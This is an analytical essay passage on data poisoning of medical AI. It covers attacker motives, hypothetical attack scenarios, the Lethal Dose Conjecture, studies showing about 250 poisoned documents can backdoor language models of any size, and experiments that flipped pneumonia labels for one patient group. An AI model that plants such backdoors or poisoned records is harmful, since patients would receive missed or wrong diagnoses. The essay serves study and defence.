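The incentives to deceive a medical model carry over only partly to poisoning its training data. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for removing a mole only if a classifier labels the photograph malignant. Fraudsters might first submit photographs of other patients' moles, then, if the insurer learned to catch that, make invisible changes to the correct patient's photograph. Both are evasion, as are most of the attacks in the article. A clinic that wants payment for one mole can get it by tampering with one photograph, whereas poisoning the training data would take far longer, might fail, and would also help every rival clinic.

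Poisoning makes more sense for someone who would gain from a lasting shift in a model's predictions across many patients. An insurer might save money if a classifier missed borderline disease. A drug company might want a classifier that measures trial results to report improvement where there is none. Finlayson and colleagues discuss this second motive, but with altered post-treatment images rather than training data. There is no evidence that any insurer or drug company has acted on these motives.

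Resentment is a more ordinary motive. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, 18 of them in health care, and asked whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. One respondent wrote that "partner employees tasked with labeling training data feel threatened by automation" and were stalling or sabotaging the work, which harmed the models. The respondent did not name the industry, but radiologists and pathologists also label data for programs that might take over some of their work, so similar sabotage is plausible in a hospital.

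### Getting in from outside

Criminals regularly break into health-care systems. In June 2026, Mid and South Essex became the latest NHS trust to confirm that attackers had stolen its patients' data in a 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which provides laboratory services to the NHS (Scroxton, 2026, *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*). That single intrusion at a shared supplier exposed patient data from several NHS bodies. IBM puts the average cost of a health-care data breach in 2026 at $6.64 million, and health care has been the costliest industry for breaches for 13 years (Diaz, 2026, *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average*).

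Imaging departments have a poor reputation for security. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) cites a finding that imaging systems had the most security issues of any connected medical devices, counting scanners, viewers, workstations and servers together. This does not seem to have improved much. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) calls radiology departments particularly vulnerable targets in its introduction to 2026 conference talks on the threats, given by four people who wrote new cybersecurity guidelines from two American radiology societies.

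Messages that carry results and reports between hospital systems are another weak point. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, noted that American hospitals had no universal way to confirm who sent a message or whether anyone had changed it on the way. A common standard was hard to reach because five companies supplied about half of the market for electronic records and hundreds of others supplied the rest. Individual hospitals may do much better now, but they replace software slowly. In 2013, most still classified diseases with a coding scheme from 1978.

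An intruder who can steal or lock an image archive could probably alter it too, so some attackers already have the access that poisoning requires. They have less financial reason to use it that way. A ransomware gang makes money by announcing itself, whereas a poisoner has to stay hidden until somebody trains a model on the altered records and puts it into use, and then has nothing to sell. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier studies that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, which are cheaper and more reliable than attacks tailored to a particular model. Nobody has yet used such tailored attacks on a large scale.

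### Eight hypothetical attacks

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and used them to construct eight attacks on health-care AI. They state that none of the eight is a documented incident.

| Hypothetical attack | Attacker | Estimated time to detection | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images make a pneumonia classifier miss cases in one demographic group | Insider with access to the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
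| Biased feedback makes a clinical language model favour certain drugs | Insider with access to the feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| False feedback makes an operating-room scheduler favour certain providers | Insider with system access | 3–6 months | Medium |
| One site in a federated pathology project causes errors on rare cancers | Compromised institution | Over 1 year | Medium |
| Fake patients recite scripted histories, which AI note-taking software records | Coordinated group | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
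| Altered historical records bias organ allocation | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| Altered records from past crises bias the allocation of intensive-care beds | Insider with access to those records | Over 1 year | Low |
| A supplier's pretrained model carries a backdoor to 50–200 institutions | State, vendor insider or competitor | Over 1 year | Medium |

A "high" confidence rating means that studies relevant to health care directly support the scenario, and no scenario is rated high. "Medium" means that similar studies in other fields support it, and "low" means that it is an extrapolation with significant uncertainty. For the pneumonia scenario, the similar studies are two general papers on backdoors, including the one in which Gu and colleagues put the sticker on the stop sign. The rest of the support is the paper's own analysis of how radiology departments work.

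The detection times are expert judgements, since measuring how long discovery takes would require discovered cases. They are also inconsistent within the article. The abstract gives a common range of 6 to 12 months, while the conclusions give "often 12-24+ months". The estimates are a reasonable warning that discovery could be slow, but they are too unreliable for planning an audit schedule.

In the image archive scenario, an insider adds 250 to 300 altered images to a training set of a million. This relies on the finding, from experiments mostly outside medicine, that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough whatever the size of the dataset. The hospital must also keep retraining its model on the archive, and the insider must know that it does. It is doubtful that someone with minimal technical skill could carry out this attack, as Abtahi and colleagues write of such attacks, because an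 insider who controls the images but not the reports is limited to clean-label attacks, which are harder.

The fake-patient scenario is the least convincing. In it, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people $100 to $400 each to attend appointments over 12 to 18 months, for a total of $20,000 to $200,000. Any of these people could reveal the scheme, whereas the impostors in paid online studies need no accomplices. Doctors would also examine the fake patients and order tests, and a healthy person's normal results would go into the record beside the invented symptoms.

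Of the scenarios that involve a diagnostic classifier, the compromised site in a joint project depends on the fewest coincidences. The site knows the project's purpose, supplies both images and labels, and is the only party that can check its records against real patients. However, Abtahi and colleagues suggest no specific motive for a hospital that would itself use the damaged model.

They conclude in their article that the question is "not if data poisoning will occur in clinical AI, but when". Eight hypothetical cases at medium or low confidence cannot support that. Abtahi was more careful in an interview for his university, Karolinska Institutet, published as *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026). Asked whether data poisoning was happening in health care now, he said no, and that the aim was to strengthen safeguards before real incidents occur.

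### The search for a real case

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately poisoning a clinical model. A web and news search turns up none, though it would miss confidential investigations and cases that hospitals settled quietly. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack on machine learning in health care. The example of data poisoning given at a 2026 session on cybersecurity in radiology was an experiment in which researchers planted medical misinformation in a language model's training data (AuntMinnieEurope, *When your AI reads the ransom note*).

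*Incident Report*, on the website AI Security Wire, claims that an attacker altered chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the East of England. It names no author, trust or software vendor, and no news outlet seems to have confirmed it, so it should not count as evidence. Even if true, it would be evasion rather than poisoning, because the alleged attacker changed images on their way to a classifier that had already been trained.

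There is slightly more evidence outside medicine. In the 2022 survey, two of the 139 respondents described poisoning. One gave the account of sabotaged labels, and the other's description was too vague to judge. A third respondent described something "kind of like a poisoning attack" that turned out to be an accident. A badly configured filter had made one family of malicious software so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. The team might have reported an attack if it had not traced the problem to the filter.

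### What researchers assume and what attackers can reach

Experiments that make poisoning look easy often let the attacker alter a large share of the training data. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared published attacks with the answers of 271 practitioners, 15.5% of whom worked for health-care companies. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 let the attacker tamper with 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three allowed more. Among the practitioners, 71.6% said no third party could access their training data, and only 6.6% said the data were public. A backdoor attack requires access to both the training data and the finished model's inputs, and only 4.7% of respondents left both open to outsiders.

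These figures are reassuring about outsiders, but they do not cover employees. A closed dataset may also contain public data, and about one in ten respondents with closed datasets took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. Almost half of all respondents also fine-tuned other people's models, which gives an attacker another route of attack.

The 10% to 30% assumption is too generous for an outsider attacking a company, but it can be about right for a participant in a clinical study whose dataset is small and has several contributors. Suppose five hospitals each send 120 patient records to a joint study. Each hospital controls 20% of the training data, in the middle of the range that Grosse and colleagues found to be rare in industry. An annotator who labels a quarter of the images also controls a share of the labels within that range.

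### Overstated, or unobserved

The lack of confirmed cases may mean that few or no attacks have happened. Researchers have warned about attacks on medical AI since at least 2018, and criminals have hacked many hospitals since then, but no poisoned clinical model has been found. The respondents to the 2022 survey who thought poisoning was irrelevant to their work had sensible reasons. Fourteen said that outsiders could not access their data, and eight doubted that anyone would be motivated enough to try. One said that their company's training data came from clinical studies it ran itself.

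But we would also expect a lack of known cases if nobody were looking for them. A developer who finds a wrong label will usually correct or delete it without asking who entered it. Public records of AI failures also depend on somebody noticing them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database, for example, collects submissions from journalists, users and researchers. Even when hospitals know about a breach, they often don't refer it to a regulator. NHS trusts have investigated 2,914 patient data breaches since 2021 and referred 409 of them to the data protection regulator, according to IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed* (2026). Many of the others may have been too minor to refer, but the trusts also differ in how they monitor access.

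Logs can also be deleted before anyone detects an attack. In December 2027, the EU's AI Act will begin to require that logs from high-risk systems be kept for at least six months. Writing about AI agents, Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this minimum period may end before anyone notices that an attacker has gradually compromised a system. Seven of the eight detection times that Abtahi and colleagues estimate are six months or longer.

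Little can be inferred about the number of attacks from the absence of public cases, because nobody knows how likely an attack is to be discovered and made public. If that chance were 1 in 20 for each attack, the probability of no public case would be about 60% after ten attacks (0.95¹⁰) and about 0.6% after 100. If it were only 1 in 1,000, the probability of no public case would still be about 90% after 100 attacks.

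The argument that poisoning is rare has to rest on motive and effort, and on those grounds it is fairly strong. Most people who want money from a hospital or an insurer have quicker ways to get it, and most people who want to harm patients can do so without tampering with a classifier. Sophisticated backdoors in clinical models are therefore probably very rare. Cruder falsification by people with ordinary access is probably more common. Carlisle found plenty of false data in the trials he checked, and at least one developer has probably deleted sabotaged labels after mistaking them for poor-quality data.

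### Ranking the deliberate routes

The order below is a judgement based on how easily someone could get access, how strong the motive is, and whether anyone has been found doing something similar.

| Rank | Route | Access needed | Motive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Providers falsify diagnosis codes | Ordinary job | Strong: higher payments | Well documented, but aimed at insurers |
| 2 | Researchers falsify study data | Ordinary job | Strong: publication or a wanted result | Documented in clinical trials, but not aimed at models |
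| 3 | Annotators sabotage labels | Ordinary job | Moderate: fear of replacement | One anonymous account, industry unknown |
| 4 | A supplier sells false data or a tampered model | Control of a product that others trust | Moderate: sales, or a state's interests | Surgisphere's unverifiable records; only experiments for models |
| 5 | A partner site sends false records | Membership of the project | Weak in most projects | Hypothetical |
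| 6 | An intruder alters an image archive | A break-in | Weak: theft and ransom pay better | Break-ins common; no confirmed poisoning |
| 7 | A technician alters images | Ordinary job, plus knowledge of how the images will be used | Weak | Hypothetical |
| 8 | Hired patients make fake visits | Hundreds of accomplices | Unclear | Hypothetical, with low confidence |

The top two routes produce deliberate contamination but not poisoning in the strict sense. The sabotaged labels come closest, but the workers responsible may only have wanted the project to fail.

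The order could change if insurers start using classifiers to decide which claims to pay. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2019 that many insurers were beginning to ask for images and text as proof that a claim was valid. Partner hospitals that supply a classifier's training data would then have a financial motive to alter their records, which they mostly lack now.

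## How many bad records a small dataset can tolerate

Ten false records would hardly matter among TAIX-Ray's 215,381 X-rays, but many clinical models are trained on data from far fewer patients. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* (Ma, Dhiman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 118 studies, published in July 2020, that built models to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease or will develop a complication. The median study used 573 patients to develop its model. Among the studies that reported how many patients had the outcome, the median was 100.

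Ma and colleagues left out imaging studies and studies that used only machine learning, but datasets in those fields are not reliably larger. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* found a median of 647 people and 195 positive cases. In *Artificial intelligence in lung cancer diagnostic imaging*, the median training set had 178 patients among the studies that reported the number. Schaefer, Lehne and colleagues (2020), in *The use of machine learning in rare diseases*, found that datasets in 211 studies typically had 20 to 99 patients.

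Some fields have more data. *Risk of bias in machine learning and statistical models*, on predicting the height or weight of children and unborn babies, found a median of 1,993 participants. Half of the studies in *Deep learning approaches for classification tasks in medical X-ray, MRI, and ultrasound* used between 1,000 and 10,000 samples. Several of these reviews cover papers from before 2021, so typical datasets may have grown since.

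### Why the number of positive cases matters more than the total

For a rare disease, the size of the whole dataset is a poor guide to how many bad records it can tolerate. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and clerical errors reverse 1% of the labels in each group. One sick patient gets the label "healthy", and 99 of the 9,900 healthy people get the label "disease". The dataset then contains 198 "disease" records, half of which are false.

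With enough records, a classifier can average out some of this damage, because the 99 mislabelled people resemble thousands of correctly labelled healthy ones. But when a developer calculates something from the disease records alone, such as a typical blood value, half of those records now come from healthy people. Impostor participants in online studies, who are mostly healthy, cause the same problem.

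Many studies have too few positive cases even if every record is correct. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* calculated a recommended minimum size for 94 studies, and 73% fell short. The median shortfall was 75 positive cases. In radiomics, which turns scans into tables of measurements, *Overlooked and underpowered* found that only 11 of 116 studies justified their sample size.

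A study that meets the minimum sample size may still have no margin for false records. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* lists the aims of the existing formulas, which include precise predictions and low overfitting (learning quirks of the training patients that don't hold for anyone else) but not resistance to contamination.

### Ten injected records and a blood test

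In an invented example, a blood biomarker averages 0 in healthy people and 2 in patients with a certain disease, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A simple classifier calculates the average of each group in its training data, sets a cut-off halfway between them, and classifies anyone above it as having the disease. With clean data the cut-off is 1.0, one standard deviation below the patients' average, so the classifier detects 84% of patients.

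Now suppose the training data contain 40 patients with the disease, and somebody adds ten injected records with the label "disease" and a biomarker value of 6. The average of the disease records becomes

(40 × 2 + 10 × 6) / 50 = 2.8

The cut-off moves to 1.4, and sensitivity drops to 73%. Of every 100 patients with the disease, the classifier now misses 27 instead of 16. With 4,000 real patients, the same ten records move the cut-off only to 1.005, and sensitivity is still 84%.

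| Real patients in the training data | Injected records | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 84% | 84% |
| 40 | 1 | 1.05 | 83% | 85% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.40 | 73% | 92% |
| 400 | 10 | 1.05 | 83% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 10 | 1.005 | 84% | 84% |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 1.40 | 73% | 92% |

One injected record among 40 patients does as much damage as ten among 400. In general, if there are P real patients and m injected records with value v, the cut-off moves by

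½ × m/(P + m) × (v − 2)

The number of healthy people does not appear in this formula, so the ten injected records move the cut-off to 1.4 whether the training data include 400 healthy people or 40,000. Those ten records are 2.2% of the whole dataset in the first case and 0.025% in the second. The poisoned share of the whole dataset can therefore make the contamination look far less serious than it is.

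Overall accuracy can also be misleading. The higher cut-off misses more patients but raises fewer false alarms, so specificity rises from 84% to 92%. If 10% of the people tested have the disease, accuracy rises from 84% to 90%, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer the contaminated classifier.

A value of 6 is four standard deviations above the real patients' average, but whoever checks the data has only the contaminated version. With 40 real patients, the ten injected records raise the average to 2.8 and the standard deviation to about 1.8, so a value of 6 is only about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. A common rule that flags anything more than three standard deviations away would miss all ten. With 4,000 real patients, the same records would shift the average much less and lie 3.9 standard deviations above it, so the rule would catch them.

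The damage also depends on the classifier's method and on which records are false. If the classifier used the median of each group instead of the average, the ten records would move the cut-off only to about 1.16, and sensitivity would be 80%. In the dataset where half of the "disease" records belonged to healthy people, the disease average would fall to 1 and the cut-off to 0.5. The classifier would then miss fewer patients but raise false alarms for 31% of healthy people instead of 16%.

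### When one patient decides a result

The fragility index measures how much a clinical trial's result depends on a few patients. It is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a statistically significant result to stop being significant. To calculate it, a statistician switches patients in the group with fewer bad outcomes from "no event" to "event", one at a time, and repeats the significance test after each switch.

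Suppose 50 patients take a new drug and 50 take a placebo. One patient on the drug has a heart attack, against nine on the placebo. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables, gives a p-value of 0.016, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance 1.6% of the time if the drug did nothing. The p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it would be 0.051 if one more patient on the drug had a heart attack. Changing one patient's outcome is enough to cross the threshold, so the trial's fragility index is 1. A wrong entry in one patient's file could therefore change whether the drug appears to work.

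The one patient who decides the trial's result can be a real case as well as a false record. A real heart attack the day after the trial closed would have made the same difference if it had happened two days earlier. So a small dataset is fragile even when its records are correct, and an attacker or a clerical error only needs to cause a change that could have happened by chance.

The index is limited as a general measure because it depends on how close a trial's p-value is to 0.05. A very large trial that barely reaches significance can also have an index of 1. A classifier's answers do not have a p-value, but we can similarly ask how many records would have to be false before the classifier changed its answer for a particular patient.

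In the blood-test example, the number of bad records needed to make the classifier miss a patient varies widely with the patient's biomarker value. Five injected records at value 6 are enough to make it miss a patient with a value of 1.2, just above the clean cut-off. For a patient with a value of 2, the average for the disease, it takes 40, as many as there are real patients.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

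*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if the best possible learning method needs n clean records to make a correct prediction for a patient, then no method can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned records in a training set of N. This limit is higher for larger datasets and lower for cases that are harder to predict.

The formal version concerns one input, x₀, whose most probable correct answer is y₀. Let n be the smallest number of clean records from which some learning method gives the answer y₀ with at least a fixed probability. Then, whatever method the developer uses on a training set of N records, an attacker can make it do no better than guessing on x₀. The number of records the attacker has to insert or remove, on average, is at most

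c × N/n

where c is a constant that the conjecture doesn't specify. The conjecture considers only methods that really learn from the labels, which rules out a program that answers "pneumonia" whatever the data say.

Suppose even the best method needs at least n records to learn, and N/n of the dataset's N records are poisoned. If we draw n records at random, we should expect about one of them to be poisoned. Intuitively, then, any sample large enough to learn from is likely to be contaminated.

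Suppose 1% of patients have a particular rash, and a classifier must learn whether the rash indicates disease A or disease B. On average, it takes about 100 records to include one patient with the rash, so a dataset of 1,000 records will include about ten. An attacker who changes the labels of those ten can make the data look exactly as they would if the rash indicated the other disease, and no method could distinguish the two cases. The tolerance, 1,000/100 = 10, is the number of records that provide evidence about what the rash indicates.

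Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. If two possible versions of the truth differ in a fraction δ of records, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ records to tell them apart. In a dataset of N records, an attacker can make one version look like the other by changing δ × N records on average.

They also prove the conjecture for several specific problems. In one, each of k classes contains a single kind of input that the learner can recognise perfectly, and it only has to learn which label belongs to which kind. It needs on the order of k clean records, and poisoning a fraction on the order of 1/k of the dataset defeats it. In another, the learner can only memorise the answers to m unrelated inputs, so m takes the place of k. In a third, which is closer to clinical data, the records of each class form a round cloud of points around an unknown centre, as the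 blood results of patients with the same disease might if we plotted them.

These proofs do not cover X-rays or hospital records, and Wang and colleagues left the general statement unproved. It is also hard to use in practice because the constant c is unknown. For a type of patient that needs 50 clean examples, a dataset of 573 gives an N/n of about 11. If c were 0.1, one poisoned record could be enough, and if c were 10, it might take more than 100. Nobody knows n for a real diagnosis either, because n is the number of examples the best possible method would need, and developers can only measure how many their own method needs.

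The conjecture also sets an upper limit on what any defence could achieve, so an ordinary classifier may tolerate fewer than N/n poisoned records. However, it assumes a strong attacker who knows how the clean data are distributed and can remove records as well as add them. A research coordinator might have both abilities, but an outsider who submits data to a public collection can usually only add records.

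*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points to a problem with extending the conjecture to attacks on all patients at once. The conjecture is about one patient at a time, so the attacker can choose a different set of poisoned records for each. An attacker targeting all patients has to choose one set, and records that cause an error for one patient may do nothing for another. Applying the conjecture to such attacks may therefore overestimate how much a few records can damage a classifier's overall performance.

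Despite these limits, the conjecture is useful for comparisons. It implies that, other things being equal, halving the dataset halves the number of poisoned records that any method could withstand, and that any method could withstand a tenth as many for a type of patient that is ten times harder to learn.

### Why 250 documents were enough for very different models

Experiments on language models seem to contradict this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Larger models normally train on more text, so the largest models received more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

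The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. This backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack was about equally strong in both, which suggests that the poisoned share of the text was not decisive.

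The researchers found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned samples between 0.1% and 5%, and the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. A model processes samples in batches and is adjusted after each one. When more of each batch was poisoned, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments toward the backdoor behavior, and that concentrating the poisoned samples in fewer batches provides fewer of these adjustments.

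Hospitals are far more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to train one from scratch, so the fine-tuning experiment is the most relevant to them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean samples, plus poisoned samples that trained it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned samples mattered much more than their share of the data.

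People usually take this result as a warning that large datasets offer little protection. It also means that a dataset a hundred times smaller was not much easier to backdoor.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs varies, so 250 is not a universal threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor in a language model that uses software tools. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no attack worked with fewer than 750. Souly and colleagues tested a few simple behaviours and say that complicated ones may need more data. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the English-to-German backdoor.

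### Share for ordinary predictions, count for backdoors

The conjecture and the experiments are compatible because they concern different inputs. In the blood-test example, every additional real patient pulls the average back towards 2, so the share of false records among the disease records determines the damage. The same holds for any attack meant to change the answer for ordinary patients, because the clean data contain similar patients with correct labels.

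Clean data does much less to counteract a backdoor. If the trigger is a mark that never appears on a genuine X-ray, every training image with the mark is poisoned, whether the dataset has 1,000 images or a million. Clean images can teach the classifier what pneumonia looks like, but none of them shows that the mark is irrelevant. The number of poisoned images still matters, because the classifier needs enough examples of the mark to learn from it. This explanation is an inference from the experiments, but it fits both sets of results.

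The studies also differ in whether the developer defends against the poison. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues, which suggests that an attack is "defendable", meaning that some training method could resist it, if the number of poisoned records grows more slowly than the dataset. A constant 250 documents meets that condition, but Souly and colleagues trained their models in the ordinary way, without a defence.

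The share of poisoned records still matters somewhat for backdoors. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a simplified model in which an attacker can make up for a smaller poisoned share, π, with a stronger trigger. A stronger trigger changes the input more, so it is easier to see. If the trained model can only weigh the features it is given, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), so a share 100 times smaller needs a trigger ten times stronger. If it learns its own features, as modern neural networks do, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/4), and the same reduction needs a trigger only about three times stronger.

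In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes when the share of bad records is small. Experiments on standard collections of small images supported the analysis. But the analysis assumes a training set so large that chance differences between records no longer matter, and that assumption fits a dataset of 178 lung cancer patients poorly.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned record can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier or a common kind of neural network. The attacker must know the size of the training set, the range of the data and details of the training method, but doesn't need to see any individual clean record. The proof requires the poisoned record to be strong enough to outweigh the clean ones. For linear classifiers, the strength that guarantees success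 increases with the size of the dataset.

Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether anyone would notice such a record. In a table of blood results, even the most basic check for impossible measurements might catch a sufficiently extreme value. The proof is a good reason not to call any number of poisoned records safe, but it does not show how often a single record would succeed as an attack in a hospital.

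A small dataset is therefore clearly more exposed to shifts in ordinary predictions, but it could make backdoors either easier or harder to plant. By the one-record proof, an attacker needs a less extreme record when the dataset is smaller. Small clinical datasets also often have many measurements per patient. If each patient has more measurements than there are patients, some combinations of measurements will not vary in the training data. Peinemann and colleagues show that an attacker can use such a combination to hide a backdoor in a linear model without changing the model's predictions on clean data.

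If a backdoor needs a few hundred altered examples, it is harder to hide in a small dataset. An insider could hide 250 altered images among a million, but in a dataset of 573 patients, 250 falsified records would be nearly half of the total.

### The claim that 100 to 500 samples can compromise medical AI

Abtahi and colleagues based their eight hypothetical attacks on the much broader claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health-care AI whatever the size of the dataset. They put the typical attack success rate at 60% or more. If they are right, collecting more data would do little to protect a hospital.

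The claim rests on a table that lists six kinds of AI system and the number of poisoned samples needed to compromise each. One column gives a medical use for each system, such as clinical documentation or radiology. But according to the column on study conditions, the language models were tested on standard text datasets or with artificial feedback, and the image classifiers mostly on CIFAR and ImageNet, two general collections of labelled pictures. Only one row mentions "some medical imaging datasets", without naming them.

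Some of the citations also fit poorly. The table cites a 2018 paper for vision transformers, a type of image model introduced in 2020. Abtahi and colleagues say that poisoning an image classifier takes about 200 to 400 samples whether it was trained on 10,000 images or 1 million, and they cite the paper in which Gu and colleagues put a sticker on a stop sign. The best evidence Abtahi and colleagues have that the number stays constant is a study by Souly and colleagues, which tested language models and found that 100 poisoned documents were too few.

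Repetition during training is one proposed explanation for why the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant as the dataset grows, but it can explain this only where the clean records do not contradict the poisoned ones. A model usually goes through its training data several times, so 250 poisoned samples seen three to five times give it 750 to 1,250 exposures, however much clean data there is. The model also sees the clean records several times, so repetition does not change the ratio of clean to poisoned exposures.

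That condition may fail in their own pneumonia scenario. Suppose the targeted demographic group supplies 100,000 of the million images, and 5,000 of those show pneumonia. If an attacker adds 250 more pneumonia images labelled "no pneumonia", about 5% of the group's pneumonia images are mislabelled. By the earlier formula for one-way errors, the classifier would change its answer only where the true chance of pneumonia was between 50% and about 52.5%. To have a larger effect with so few images, the attacker would need a trigger that the group's genuine images lack, and would also have to get it onto future patients' X-rays.

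The article is also inconsistent about dataset size. It says that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data, but also that small, specialised datasets "amplify vulnerability". It says such datasets have 10,000 to 50,000 images. The smallest dataset in its table has 1,000 samples, and the smallest image dataset has 10,000, so the table contains no evidence about training sets with a few hundred patients.

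For datasets of that size, "100 to 500 samples" is a large number. If a dataset has 1,000 records, 250 false ones are a quarter of it. In the median study reviewed by Ma and colleagues, 250 would be two and a half times the number of genuine positive cases. An attacker who controlled that many records could do serious damage without a backdoor, and ordinary errors in far fewer records could too. In the blood-test example, ten false records made the classifier miss 11 more of every 100 patients.

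## What poisoned records have done to medical models in experiments

The blood-test figures came from an invented dataset. Since at least 2015, researchers have also poisoned real medical data in experiments, trained models on it and measured the damage. The researchers controlled every step, so their results show what false records can do once in a training set, but not how often an attacker would manage to put them there.

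### Worse answers for everyone

In early studies, researchers tried to make models worse for all patients. In *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015) tested six learning algorithms on five health-care datasets. Their attacks could target either a particular error or errors of any kind. An attacker who had only summary statistics of the training data could still carry them out, and an attacker with no access to the data sometimes could too, though with less effect. The researchers proposed watching for unusual changes in accuracy as a countermeasure.

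In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) attacked a regression model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding if the dose is too high. The attack changed the predicted dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%, and for a tenth of those patients by 359%. For someone who needs 5 mg a day, a 93% change would mean either almost 10 mg or about a third of a milligram.

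The attacker did this by adding false patients whose measurements and doses all lay within the range of the real ones, so a check for impossible values would not have caught them. The most effective ones had values near the ends of that range and pulled the model towards them, much as the ten injected records pulled the average in the blood-test example. In one version of the attack, the attacker knew the training data and the trained model. In another, the attacker knew only which measurements and learning method the developer used, and had to collect similar data.

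Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence, TRIM, which repeatedly sets aside the records that fit the model worst and retrains on the others. A later version of *Manipulating Machine Learning* corrects a bug's effect on the results, which had made TRIM look better than it was, but TRIM still beat earlier defences.

A hospital with a clean test set would probably notice a model that gets most doses badly wrong. Most later experiments have used attacks that are harder to notice, but some still use cruder ones. *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions* (2026) added biased records and random noise to the training data of a decision tree that predicts Parkinson's disease. Accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points in the analysis by race, 9.4 in the analysis by gender and 6.6 in the analysis by age.

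### Missed pneumonia in one group of patients

An attacker who wants to stay hidden can confine the errors to one group, like the dialysis patients in the invented test. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested this on a public set of 26,684 chest X-rays from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). They trained DenseNet121, a common image classifier, on about 18,500 of the X-rays. For each experiment they chose a group by sex, age or both, and changed between 5% and 100% of its "pneumonia" labels to "no finding". They did not change the images or the test labels. An attacker using this method must be able to edit labels and must know or guess each patient's age and sex, but doesn't need to know anything about the model.

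Patients under 20, who supplied 1,071 (6%) of the training images, were the most affected age group. When the researchers changed 75% of this group's pneumonia labels, the classifier missed significantly more pneumonia cases in the group, but its performance across all patients did not change significantly. If a fifth of the group's images showed pneumonia, the researchers would have changed about 160 labels, or less than 1% of the training set.

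The average barely changed because under-20s made up only about 8% of the test images. If they also made up 8% of the pneumonia cases, missing another 20 of every 100 cases in this group would raise the overall share of missed cases by 1.6 percentage points.

Even among patients under 20, the area under the ROC curve did not change significantly despite the damage. This area measures how well the classifier ranks patients, and the ranking stays the same if the classifier lowers all their scores by a similar amount. More of the sick patients then fall below the cut-off, which reduces sensitivity. A developer who checked the area under the curve for each group, but not sensitivity, could have missed the attack.

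Kulkarni and colleagues call the attack "undetectable", which is too strong, since it showed up in their own breakdown by group. The attack also required a large share of false labels. After they changed half of the pneumonia labels for under-20s, the classifier still missed a slightly smaller share of cases in that group than among all patients. The group's miss rate rose above the overall rate only at some point between 50% and 75% of labels changed.

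The earlier formula for one-way errors would suggest a stronger effect because it assumed a cut-off of one half. Kulkarni and colleagues chose a cut-off that balances sensitivity and specificity, which is usually lower when most patients are healthy. If the cut-off is 0.2, for example, images that would otherwise get a probability of 0.9 stay above it until more than 78% of their pneumonia labels are false.

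The claim that overall performance does not suffer is less convincing when the poisoning targets a large group. Women and girls were the patients in 41% of the test images. If the classifier missed another 20 of every 100 pneumonia cases among them, the overall share of missed cases would rise by about eight percentage points, unless results for men and boys improved. The researchers found no significant overall change when they targeted this group, but they trained only five models for each setting, so they could have missed a real change.

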